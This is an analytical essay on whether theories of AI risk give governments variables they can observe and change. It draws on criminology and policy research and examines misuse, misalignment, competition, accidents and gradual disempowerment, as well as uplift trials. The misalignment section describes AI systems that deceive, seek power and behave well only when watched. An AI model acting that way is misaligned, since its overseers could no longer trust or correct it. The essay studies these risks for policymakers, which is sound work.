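# What makes a theory of AI risk usable for policy

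## What a government needs to know before it can act on a theory of risk

A theory of AI risk is a general account of what causes AI systems to do serious harm, and through which steps. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have proposed many such theories, and legislators in several countries now write AI rules with some of them in mind. Most of the debate is about whether the theories are true. But governments also need a theory they can act on, and officials may learn from a true theory where the harm comes from and still find nothing in it that they can do.

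A theory can explain a harm without showing a government how to reduce it. Geologists explain earthquakes by the movement of tectonic plates, which no government can stop. A government can reduce the damage by changing its building code, but to write a good one, its engineers need to know much more about walls than about plates. Researchers in criminology, public administration and technology policy debated this gap long before anyone had to regulate AI, and their work provides most of the ideas a government needs to judge whether it can use a theory.

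### Harms, frontier models and training compute

Theories of AI risk describe several kinds of harm. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do damage he could not have done alone, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. In loss of control, an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and people fail to correct it or switch it off. Other theories concern malfunctions in places such as hospitals and power grids. Still others concern the spread of AI through a whole society, where no single system does anything remarkable and the damage comes, say, from a few firms or officials gaining power that nobody can check. The kind of harm affects where a government can intervene. Misuse involves a person with a motive, so a government might act on the person, the model or the materials he needs. With loss of control, many of the decisive steps take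 place during training, on a company's own computers.

Many of the more serious scenarios concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, because its developer trained it on a very large body of text and other data rather than for one task. A model stops being a frontier model when others overtake it, even if the model itself has not changed. Anyone drafting a law on frontier models therefore needs a way to identify them.

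One way is by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A model contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists in adjusting them step by step so that the model's outputs improve. The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole process. (FLOP per second, the speed of a chip, is a different quantity.) For the common kind of language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

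training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³), which are words or pieces of words, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time, which is a good part of its appeal to regulators. Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for that because it is easy to measure.

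### Causes that officials can change

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, centred *Thinking About Crime* (1975) on the difference between explaining crime and making policy about it. According to The Harvard Crimson (1976), he was an expert on government bureaucracies who had drifted into criminology by studying police departments, and his proposals aimed to curb the rise in crime without addressing its causes.

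The criminologists Wilson attacked looked for root causes, the deep conditions such as poverty, family life and neighbourhood that make people likely to offend. Wilson's complaint, as Robert Poole described it in Reason's 1976 review, *Thinking About Crime*, was that these theories were hard to prove and that officials could do almost nothing with them even if they were true. Family background may well explain why one boy becomes a burglar and another does not. Yet "government has no way of changing in any systematic fashion family backgrounds", Wilson wrote, and he thought the same was true of deep-seated attitudes, friendships and media images. Even if a government could change these things, its programmes would have to cover the 95 people who are unlikely to offend to be certain of reaching the 5 who are, and its power to direct the inner life of families would endanger values that its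 citizens hold dear. Officials also cannot tell in advance who the 5 are, which Wilson did not treat as a separate difficulty.

For Wilson, policy analysis starts from a desired result, such as less crime, and asks what a democratic government may legitimately do to achieve it. His answer relied heavily on punishment, especially on making it certain. A court cannot change a robber's childhood, but it decides whether he goes to prison, and researchers can try to estimate how that decision affects the crime rate. Poole reports an estimate by Shlomo and Reuel Shinnar that serious crime in New York would fall by two thirds if everyone convicted of a serious crime spent three years in prison, solely because those people would be locked up.

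The depth of a cause is a poor guide to whether officials can change it. In *Crime and the Conservatives*, Currie accused Wilson of confusing two claims. The first, which Currie found difficult to take seriously, is that crime has no root causes or that nobody can find them. The second is about what government has the power to change, and it has to be established separately for each cause. Wilson had compared prisons to hospitals, arguing that a country does not disprove its need for hospitals by pointing out that it already hospitalises a great many people. Currie replied that anyone who wants to know why so many people are ill must look at sanitation, nutrition and environmental hazards, or the country will go on building hospitals forever. This is a good reply, because bad sanitation is about as deep a cause of disease as one could name, and governments can address it by building sewers.

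Wilson was less absolute than the quarrel suggests. In a letter to The Harvard Crimson, Wilson (1983) insisted that nobody has to choose between deterring crime and improving social conditions. He also had a theory of what causes crime. A reassessment of the book after fifty years in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute and friendly to Wilson, traces much of his thinking to the idea that communities restrain crime through informal norms, and that disorder wears those norms down. He and George Kelling later built the "broken windows" theory on this idea, and proposed that police should deal with rowdiness and public drunkenness to support the community's own restraint. An officer on the street can see disorder and do something about it, which is not true of family background.

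Criminologists after Wilson moved further from causal theory than he had. Sampson, Winship and Knight (2013), in *Translating Causal Claims*, describe the change as one from "the causes of an effect" (why is there crime?) to "the effects of a cause" (what did this policing programme do?), with the randomised experiment as the preferred kind of evidence. They welcome the rigour and deny that it settles policy. An experiment shows that a treatment changed an outcome for certain people in a certain place, whereas a policy changes the rules of the game, and organisations and individuals then adjust to the new rules. Sampson and colleagues take from the economist James Heckman a division of policy analysis into three questions:

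- What did a past intervention do?
- What would the same intervention do in a different setting?
- What would an intervention do that nobody has ever tried?

Experiments can ideally help evaluate past measures. Heckman holds that an analyst needs a theory of why things work as they do to judge an untried measure, or a past measure in a new setting. Rules for frontier models mostly count as untried, because the record of such rules is short and the models keep changing. An official who took Wilson to mean that causal theory is useless would therefore have very little to go on. Officials need a causal theory that includes at least one cause they can change.

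### Four types of knowledge

Wilson was concerned with what officials can change. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman set out in more detail what they must know. His subject is technocracy, which usually means rule by experts, but he uses the word for any political order that aims to solve, mitigate or prevent social and economic problems among its people. By this definition, voters who judge a government by whether inflation fell are technocrats too. As Gunn (2020) explains in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, Friedman asks whether technocracy relieves suffering as it is supposed to. Earlier critics had attacked it as undemocratic.

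Kevin Corcoran, who reviewed the book for the economics site Econlib, reproduces the list. Technocrats need to know:

1. which social problems are real and also significant, because they touch many people or hurt a few people badly;
2. what causes those problems, and preferably what might cause others later;
3. which actions would solve, reduce or prevent them;
4. what those actions cost, unintended costs included.

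Corcoran describes what happens when one of these is missing. Officials who misjudge significance spend resources on minor or imaginary problems and have less left for serious ones. He compares officials who don't know a problem's causes to a doctor who reads the symptoms correctly but diagnoses the wrong disease. The doctor's treatment is wasted effort at best and may kill the patient. If the diagnosis is right but the remedy doesn't work, the money is still gone, and perhaps also the chance to pay for a remedy that would have worked. Even a remedy that works may do more damage than the disease.

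An earlier version of the list is closer to Wilson. Friedman (2017), in *From Political Ignorance to Political Polarization*, named five items, starting with which problems are "real and actionable". A real problem could therefore fail the test because nobody can act on it. He also included which politicians can push a policy through, which he thought was relatively easy to find out. He thought knowledge of costs might be unattainable, because he doubted that anyone can reliably predict how people will respond to a policy.

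Friedman proposed to call a technocratic regime legitimate by its own standards if it tends to do more good than harm overall, including unintended harm. Its decision makers have to be right more often than not about which problems exist, roughly how important each one is and what causes it, and they have to solve problems well enough to do more good than harm. A government can meet this standard despite many failures and without ever finding the best policy available. This tolerance for failure suits most of what governments do, because the errors are moderate in size and the successes can make up for them. It is a poor fit for theories of AI risk that predict a catastrophe, because a single mistake could outweigh a long run of modest successes, whether officials fail to prevent a disaster or take a very costly measure against a danger that did not exist.

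### Vaccines and reading lessons

In "Three rules for technological fixes", a 2008 article in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to explain why some social problems yield to organised effort within years while others resist it for generations. A technological fix is a device or technique that deals with a social problem without first reforming people or institutions. They based their argument on comparing vaccination with the teaching of reading, both of which researchers have studied at length. Vaccines have brought great progress against disease, while no method of teaching children to read has gained lasting dominance. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading methods had become more effective even over a century.

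Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution. With a vaccine, nearly everything that prevents the disease is in the syringe. Vaccines work very reliably even in the American health system, which Sarewitz and Nelson call notoriously dysfunctional. The success of a reading method depends on the teacher, the pupil and the school. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, writes that vaccines work everywhere, while the best way to teach reading depends so heavily on circumstances that researchers have never reached a consensus.

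The second rule is that people must be able to assess the effects of the fix by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria. For example, a child either catches measles or does not. This clarity also helps politically, because it allows doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators to coordinate. Vaccines have met with moral and practical opposition from the beginning. Sarewitz and Nelson think vaccines kept advancing despite this partly because their effectiveness is so hard to dispute.

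According to the third rule, research contributes most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The core of vaccination is more than two centuries old and came from trial and folk wisdom, long before anybody had a good theory of infection. The first vaccinators could control a disease they could hardly explain, unlike Wilson's criminologists, who had explanations for crime but no means of controlling it.

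Sarewitz accepts research on problems that fail these rules, but he asks funders to describe the work honestly, as exploration that may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure.

Sarewitz and Nelson wrote their rules for people who decide where research money goes. They applied them to climate change, where Hill reports that they favoured research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy. Applying the rules to legislation takes some care, because a statute works through inspectors, company lawyers and judges. Sarewitz and Nelson hold that outcomes become far harder to improve when knowledge has to pass through training, incentives, organisations or public policy. On this view, most AI regulation is more like the reading lesson than the vaccine. The exception would be a law requiring a technical safeguard that works the same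 way wherever a developer installs it.

### The four criteria

Together, this work yields four criteria for a theory of AI risk that a government intends to act on, though no single author lists all four. The criteria use three terms. A variable is a quantity or condition that, according to a theory, makes harm more or less likely. A lever is a government's legal or administrative means of changing a variable, such as a licence, an audit or a fine. A side effect is any cost or new risk that a measure creates besides its intended result, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This definition is broader than Friedman's usage, which treats every unintended cost as unanticipated. Corcoran reasonably objects to that usage, since officials often foresee a cost and accept it.

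| Criterion | Question | Source | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable and alterable variables | Can officials see the conditions that lead to harm, and change them? | Wilson on family background, quoted in Reason; "actionable" problems in Friedman | Officials have an explanation and nothing to act on |
| Measurable effects | Can anyone tell whether the change reduced the harm? | Sarewitz and Nelson on clear criteria, in ASU News | Useless measures survive, and useful ones cannot be defended |
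| Reliable levers | Does a law or an agency bring the change about in practice? | Friedman's knowledge of effective actions, in Econlib; Sarewitz and Nelson on embodied cause and effect, in ASU News | The rule exists on paper and the variable stays where it was |
| Limited side effects | Are the costs and new risks small enough to accept? | Friedman's knowledge of costs, in Econlib | The cure does more damage than the disease |

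The table has no row for two of Friedman's requirements, that the problem is significant and that the causal account is correct. The criteria presuppose a reasonable case for both. A false theory can look usable for a time, because officials can observe a variable and change it by law, and learn only from the measured effects that it had nothing to do with the harm.

A measure can also meet some of the criteria and fail another. Kelling and others evaluated police foot patrols in Newark, an experiment that City Journal describes. The city was able to put officers on foot, but crime rates stayed the same. Residents still felt safer and believed that crime had fallen. Anyone who relied on a survey of residents would have wrongly concluded that the patrols reduced crime.

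American prison policy went wrong in a different way. In *Thinking About Punishment*, Kleiman (2014), a disciple of Wilson, regrets having helped to argue for more prisons. At the Justice Department in 1979, he estimated the punishment a burglar could expect by dividing the total days people spent behind bars for burglary in a year by the number of burglaries. The result for 1976 was about six days per burglary, which seemed absurdly little, and he began to urge the building of prisons. More than twenty years passed before he compared that punishment with what burglars gained. The average burglary had brought in about $240, or $40 for each day behind bars. Burglars were already risking prison for very little money, so they could hardly have been the careful calculators that the economic theory of crime assumed, and longer sentences had little prospect of deterring them.

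By then the prison population was on its way to five times its historical level. Courts could see and change prison terms, and prisons did reliably hold people. Kleiman came to regard mass incarceration as a social threat on a par with crime itself, and by his account Wilson did too. Besides the arithmetic, Kleiman blames the way he and Wilson treated punishment as a morally neutral or justified tool, which led them to neglect its inherent risks, including the effect of a crueler policy on the character of the politicians, officials and citizens who adopt it.

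## Variables that officials can observe and change

Wilson objected to root causes because a government cannot change them. Officials who use theories of AI risk often get stuck earlier, because two careful people might measure a cause such as "misaligned goals" or "racing" quite differently, or because only one company's staff can see it. The loose phrase "identifiable variable" covers three separate requirements. Someone must be able to define the variable, an outsider such as a regulator or auditor must be able to observe it, and someone must be able to change it.

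A variable can be poorly defined, hard for officials to observe, or impossible for them to change. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, reports that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. A legislature that orders companies to use "fair" algorithms without choosing a definition has therefore not told them what to do. The time a teenager spends with a chatbot is easy to define, but often only the platforms under suspicion control the data. Governments cannot change the moon's pull on the sea, even though physicists can define and measure it very precisely.

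### Woodward's account of causes

The philosopher James Woodward holds that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, an account he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. One of his stock examples is the moon's effect on the tides.

A great deal depends on what counts as an intervention. The needle of a barometer drops before a storm, so anyone who sees it drop should expect bad weather. Anyone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, and the finger breaks the connection between pressure and needle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that somebody has set, as opposed to one that somebody has merely observed:

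P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

Woodward lays down four conditions for an intervention on X:

- It alone determines X, and so cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself come from something that affects Y by such a route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

An intervention can change an outcome without working through its intended mechanism. For example, patients who take a useless pill may recover because treatment of any kind encourages them, and a doctor who overlooks this will credit the drug.

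This way of thinking suits policy because a law is itself an attempt to intervene. A causal claim in Woodward's form is already a prediction of what a law would do, and an official can ask what somebody would have to change, from which value to which other value. The effect of moving X from x′ to x is

effect = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

where B stands for the background circumstances. A minimum period of safety testing, for instance, might prevent harm in an industry that rushes its products and change nothing in one that already tests for longer. Omissions count as causes too. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, and a developer who skips a test can cause an accident in the same sense.

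For Woodward, something can be a cause even if no human can intervene on it. The moon counts as a cause of the tides because we can use physics to work out what would happen if its pull were different. An official can therefore accept a theory as true and still have no use for its main cause. He can also leave some questions to philosophers. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, grants that one might prefer to explain a drug's effect by underlying laws and mechanisms, but a health ministry can buy a drug that works before anyone has settled how to explain its effect.

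Several statisticians and epidemiologists go further than Woodward and call a causal claim unclear when people could change the cause in different ways with different results. This problem applies to regulating "AI capability". A developer can limit what a model does by training a smaller one, removing virology from its training data, or teaching it to refuse certain requests. These changes would have different effects on the risk, so an official who knows only that capability causes harm does not yet know which change to require.

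Few laws meet all four of Woodward's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "soft" interventions, which add an influence while leaving the existing causes in place, as when an experimenter gives randomly chosen people money on top of their earnings. A subsidy for safety testing would be soft in this sense, since developers would still have commercial reasons to hurry.

### The five theories

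*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,612 AI risks collected from 65 earlier classifications. Five theories cover most of the catastrophic ones. These theories overlap and can all be true at once.

Slattery and colleagues describe misaligned AI systems, which act against the goals of their designers or users because of a flaw in design or training, and which may use deception or manipulation to gain power. The scenario that ends in human extinction relies on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so systems with very different goals would all try to get it.

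The central variable, the system's goals, is hard for officials to observe or change. Developers influence goals through training, but nobody can read them from a model's parameters. An outsider has to infer them from behaviour, and a deceptive system would behave well whenever it expected to be watched. Officials can more easily observe and change a system's permissions, meaning the accounts, tools, money and computers it can use without asking anyone. A developer can list and withdraw these, and an auditor with access to the company's records can check the list.

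Slattery and colleagues count cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and propaganda as deliberate misuse. Officials seldom see an attacker's intent in time and can do little to change it. A model's abilities are easier to test, but many of them also have good uses. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps with both vaccines and weapons. Access is a more promising variable, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are and close accounts. The developer loses this control once it publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run a copy.

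**Accidents in complex systems.** The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems with many interacting parts that are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part affects the next before anyone can react. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the theory as claiming that small failures in such systems will sometimes combine into a catastrophe, even if each component seems to work as intended. On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Investigators traced the crash to one very large sell order and the high-frequency trading algorithms that reacted to it. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because automated trading had spread over years, but it fits Perrow's theory at least as well.

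Complexity is hard to define, because systems rank differently depending on whether one counts parts, connections or possible states. It is also hard to observe from outside when each firm knows only its own algorithm. Coupling is easier to define, as the time people have to react before a fault spreads. A stock exchange can lengthen that time by halting trading when prices move too fast, and an operator who lets AI systems act on one another's output could build in similar pauses.

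**Competition can erode caution.** Slattery and colleagues define this risk as a race in which AI developers or states build and deploy systems quickly to gain an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe ones. The theory is prominent in policy debates, but only 1% of the risks in their database fall under it. The Institute for Law & AI describes the commercial version, in which competitive pressure leads developers to cut corners on safety work that brings them no market advantage.

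"Competitive pressure" could mean the number of rivals, the months between the leader and the next company, or the revenue a company would lose by releasing late. An outsider can count rivals but can only estimate the rest. Governments can change the structure of a domestic industry through competition law. They have no comparable power over a race between states, so Chin argues that the remedies for that race lie much more in managing relations between countries than in AI development.

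*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people entirely. If AI systems take over the work, both the steering and the dependence weaken. Trouble in one area then spreads to others, for instance when companies use wealth from automation to influence legislation. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI system planned it.

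Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators to track whether humans are losing influence to AI. Statisticians already calculate one of them, labour's share of national income, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Others are the AI share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Most of these would require new data from companies.

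None of the indicators measures influence itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency by a number between 0 and 1, but concedes that assessing it involves normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The number also doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a country where ten people decide everything might score as high as one where everybody has a small say.

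A more concrete indicator might come from records of how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, and researchers can count these patterns if a company gives them access. It distinguishes this disempowerment from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The two are connected if teams of humans and AI systems whose output departs from human values still outcompete people working alone, but counting conversations could not establish whether they do.

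Organised opposition should be among the variables, as Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, and officials can observe it in elections, strikes and opinion polls. Jedlička says the theory of Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the people who would fight back. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. He also points out that people respond to what they believe about a situation, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. An official index of human influence could likewise affect what it measures, because a fall in the index might set off protests that reverse the fall.

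Nobody can change the central variable as a whole, because humanity has "no defined locus of authority" (*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026) and its goals emerge from countless people and institutions. A government controls only its own part. Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on the revenue they generate. They expect measures that limit AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, since the more such a measure costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

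The tax is an instructive case. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax", a kind of robot tax, partly as a defence against gradual disempowerment. It compares the danger to states that live on oil revenue and so have little reason to look after their citizens. But a state that lives on taxes from AI would be in much the same position, and Kulveit and colleagues warn about this outcome. The tax has two routes to human influence. It may slow the replacement of workers, an effect we can call a. It also changes the treasury's dependence on AI revenue by an amount b, and each unit of that dependence changes human influence by c. In a simple linear model,

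net effect = a + bc

Here *a* is positive and *bc* is negative, so the tax could help, do harm or have no net effect. *Position* recommends passing the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to do so. This might get the tax enacted, but the treasury would still come to depend on the revenue. The tax rate meets all three demands, but an official still would not know whether to raise or lower it.

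| Theory | Variable | Can someone define it? | Can an outsider observe it? | Can someone change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that seek power | The system's goals | Loosely | Only through behaviour, which may mislead | Developers try to, through training |
| | The system's permissions | Yes | Yes, with company records | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse | The attacker's intent | Yes | Seldom in time | Hardly |
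| | Access to the model | Yes | Yes, if the developer hosts it | Yes, until the developer publishes the parameters |
| Accidents in complex systems | Complexity | In several ways | In part | At a high cost |
| | Time to react to a fault | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Competition that erodes caution | Pressure from rivals | In several ways | In part | Within one country |
| | Days of testing per release | Yes | Yes, with company records | Yes |
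| Gradual disempowerment | Human influence | Only with value judgments | Through proxies | Nobody controls the whole |
| | Labour's share of income | Yes | Yes, in official statistics | In part, through taxes and rules |

In every theory, the central variable is the hardest for officials to observe and change. The variables they can use are mostly ordinary facts about the AI system's surroundings, such as who has access to it and how long people have to react. These variables are usually less strongly connected to the harm, and someone has to establish that connection separately.

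### A worked case: days of testing per release

Turning a theory into a variable that officials can observe and change takes work. For the claim that competition shortens safety testing, the obvious indicator is the number of days of testing per release. This could be measured from the day testers receive the version of a model that the developer intends to sell to the day the first customer can use it. But developers often keep adjusting a model during testing, so a rule using this measure has to specify how large a change restarts the count. It also has to specify whether a trial with a few selected customers ends the count.

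Once those choices are made, the indicator can be checked and compared over time. Both dates are in the developer's records, and an outside tester can confirm when their own work began. Suppose a company tested one model for 60 days, the next for 30 and the one after that for 10, while its rivals released competing products. The theory predicts this pattern, and officials could see it before any harm occurred.

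A legislature can also change testing time directly by setting a minimum, such as 30 days. Competition would then no longer affect testing time, at least among the companies the law covers, since none of them could gain a lead by testing for less than the minimum. The government also wouldn't have to judge whether an industry with many developers is safer than one with few. The Institute for Law & AI gives reasons for both views. Many developers might be safer because, among other reasons, one may catch a problem that another has missed, and a single failure matters less. They might be more dangerous because companies cut corners and regulators have dozens of them to watch. An official who tries to weaken competition could therefore increase the risk.

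The main thing that the number of days of testing before release leaves out is effort. Two testers who work for 30 days put in 60 tester-days, while twenty testers who work for 10 days put in 200, yet the second company looks three times as hasty. Automated tests widen the gap, because software can do in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks. The number of days also doesn't show how much access the testers had, whether the developer fixed what they found, or whether the tests measured the right thing. A longer wait before release protects customers, but it doesn't prevent harm that starts inside the company, where staff may use the model throughout the testing period.

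Past records could mislead officials in the same way as the barometer. A developer may test a model for longer precisely because early results were alarming. Releases with 60 days of testing might then cause more harm on average than releases with 10, even if every additional day of testing reduced the danger:

P(harm | 60 days) > P(harm | 10 days), although P(harm | do(60 days)) < P(harm | do(10 days))

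Anyone who read the records without allowing for this would conclude that testing is dangerous.

Once a minimum testing period is in force, companies have a reason to meet it with little effort. They can hand over an unfinished version early so that the period starts sooner, or spread the same few tests over more days. Testing time is therefore more reliable as a warning sign than as a legal requirement on its own. A regulator relying on it should also ask for the number of tester-days, the terms of access, and a list of what the developer changed as a result.

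### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

The testing case used a causal chain, from competition through testing to harm, to find a link that a government could change. Risk pathway models extend this approach to a whole catastrophe. Chin builds them for six kinds of risk. Each model includes a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event in which the harm occurs, and the consequence, with a flowchart showing the steps between them.

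In Chin's model of a biological attack, the hazard is a biological design tool, a specialised AI system that helps researchers design biological agents. The pathway runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer builds the tool and makes it available.
2. Someone with bad intentions gains access to it.
3. He designs a biological agent with its help.
4. He produces the agent.
5. He releases it.
6. The agent infects people and may cause a pandemic.

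Officials can check each step against the three demands. They cannot act on the intention in step 2, but the developer can restrict access. Design happens on a computer and may leave no trace visible to outsiders. Production requires materials and equipment that suppliers sell. If the attacker has to complete every step, a government needs to block only one. To find out who could do this, officials can compare the pathway with the primer's list of seven groups of actors: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, developers, deployers, supporting platforms and end users.

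The pathways also show that the points in the chain where measures can help depend on the theory. For a cyberattack, Chin identifies measures at every stage. Developers can limit what models can do, possible victims can strengthen their defences, and others can contain the damage. For a sudden loss of control, nearly all the measures come at the start, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual loss of control, they come late, because the hazard is AI with broad capabilities, which is largely desirable. Few governments would want to prevent it, so they have to manage how it enters the economy and protect people's ability to meet their needs.

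These models have limits, several of which Chin acknowledges. Each flowchart shows one scenario out of many, and none gives probabilities. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent system makes bioweapons and builds drones. Even if a government guarded against each step of that story, a real system might take another route. Blocking a single step also fails when there are many simultaneous routes to harm, as in gradual disempowerment, because the others remain open. Officials do better to look for steps that many scenarios share. For example, an attacker with a chatbot, one with a design tool and one with only a university education all need biological materials.

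### Protection further along the pathway

A critic who reasons like Wilson might argue that even a true theory is useless to a government if it doesn't identify a cause that officials can change. If officials cannot observe a system's goals or change an attacker's mind, the critic would say, they should stop reading about those subjects and look for a problem they can solve.

Officials can limit the harm from a cause they cannot control, as building codes do with earthquakes. To guard against biological attacks, a government can require companies that sell genetic material and laboratory supplies to check each customer's order and identity. The seller does not need to know whether an AI system helped with the design. The relevant variable is the share of sellers who carry out the checks properly. A regulator can define this variable, measure it by placing suspicious test orders, and raise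 it through licensing or fines. The theory of misuse helps officials because it identifies production as a step the attacker cannot skip, even though they cannot observe or change its central cause, the attacker's intent.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends strengthening defences, where possible, over trying to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. It borrows an image from Vitalik Buterin, an advocate of defensive technology, of armouring the sheep instead of defanging the wolves. Its examples include better ventilation in buildings, faster vaccine development, and AI systems that find and repair weaknesses in software. These measures also work against threats that don't involve AI, so the money spent on them is not wasted if the theory turns out to be wrong.

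Checks on sales don't stop everyone. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, and Chin notes that the perpetrator had access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and dry the spores. A person in that position may never place an order that a seller would question. The checks are most effective against outsiders who have no laboratory, who are also the people an AI system might help most.

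For some dangers there is no later step to protect. The primer gives the example of nuclear weapons. No adequate defence against them exists, so governments have had to rely on deterrence and on limiting their spread. In its strongest form, the theory of misaligned systems that seek power comes close to describing a danger of this kind. Its proponents typically do not spell out how the catastrophe would happen, and present it as the default outcome once superintelligence exists. If they are right that such a system would find a way around any particular defence, a government gains little from guarding one step. It is left with the variables at the start of the pathway: which systems developers build, how capable those systems become, and what developers permit them to do.

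## Measuring how much a change reduces harm

Suppose a legislature orders 30 days of safety testing before each release, and serious accidents with AI fall from ten in one year to six in the next. The law may have prevented four accidents. But the models may also have become more reliable for other reasons, or the second year may have been lucky. To work out what the law achieved, officials would have to compare the second year with the same year without the law:

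harm prevented = Y(do no law, B) − Y(do law, B)

Y is now the number of accidents, and B is again the background circumstances, which must be the same in both terms. Only one version of the year takes place, and the other is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the government had acted differently.

Causal identification means finding something observable that can stand in for the counterfactual. Random assignment does this best. Apart from the treatment, the treated and untreated groups then differ only by chance, so the untreated group shows roughly how the treated group would have fared without it. Governments can seldom assign a national law at random, so they have to find a comparison, such as a country that did not pass the law, and argue that the two countries would otherwise have developed alike.

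A fair comparison can still be too small to detect an effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For rare outcomes, power depends mostly on the number of events, so researchers can follow thousands of people and learn little. A large enough study can also cover different people or a different year from those the policy concerns. External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds elsewhere, and Heckman treated it as a separate question for policy.

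### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Experiments on AI and biological weapons typically measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. A chatbot that explains how to grow bacteria adds little risk if the same explanation is available in any library. Measuring marginal risk keeps officials from blaming AI for dangers that existed before it.

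Researchers usually approach this measurement through "uplift", the gain in what people can do with AI compared with similar people without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) does not use "uplift" as its main term, because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because different groups of researchers use it for different questions. Uplift also differs from risk, since a more capable novice adds to the danger only if he wants to do harm, can get the materials and escapes detection.

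The size of the marginal risk depends on what counts as an existing tool. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) use public tools without the AI model as their baseline, in practice a search engine, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, instead uses another AI model as the baseline. It describes a small trial that tested whether Reflection's model Beam gives novices more help than Kimi K3, a competing model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus.

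Reflection's baseline makes sense for a company that is deciding on a release, since an attacker without Beam could turn to Kimi K3. But if every developer compares its model with the last one on the market, each can report a small marginal risk while the total keeps rising. Five releases in a row that each add 10% to an attacker's chance of success raise it by 61% together:

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

A regulator who wants to know the total therefore needs a baseline that stays fixed, such as the internet without AI.

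### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

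The participants' only training was in safety rules, plus a short introduction to using AI. They received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three transfers to fresh dishes, and had to work out how to reach them and which materials to ask for. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing cells, assembling DNA molecules and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

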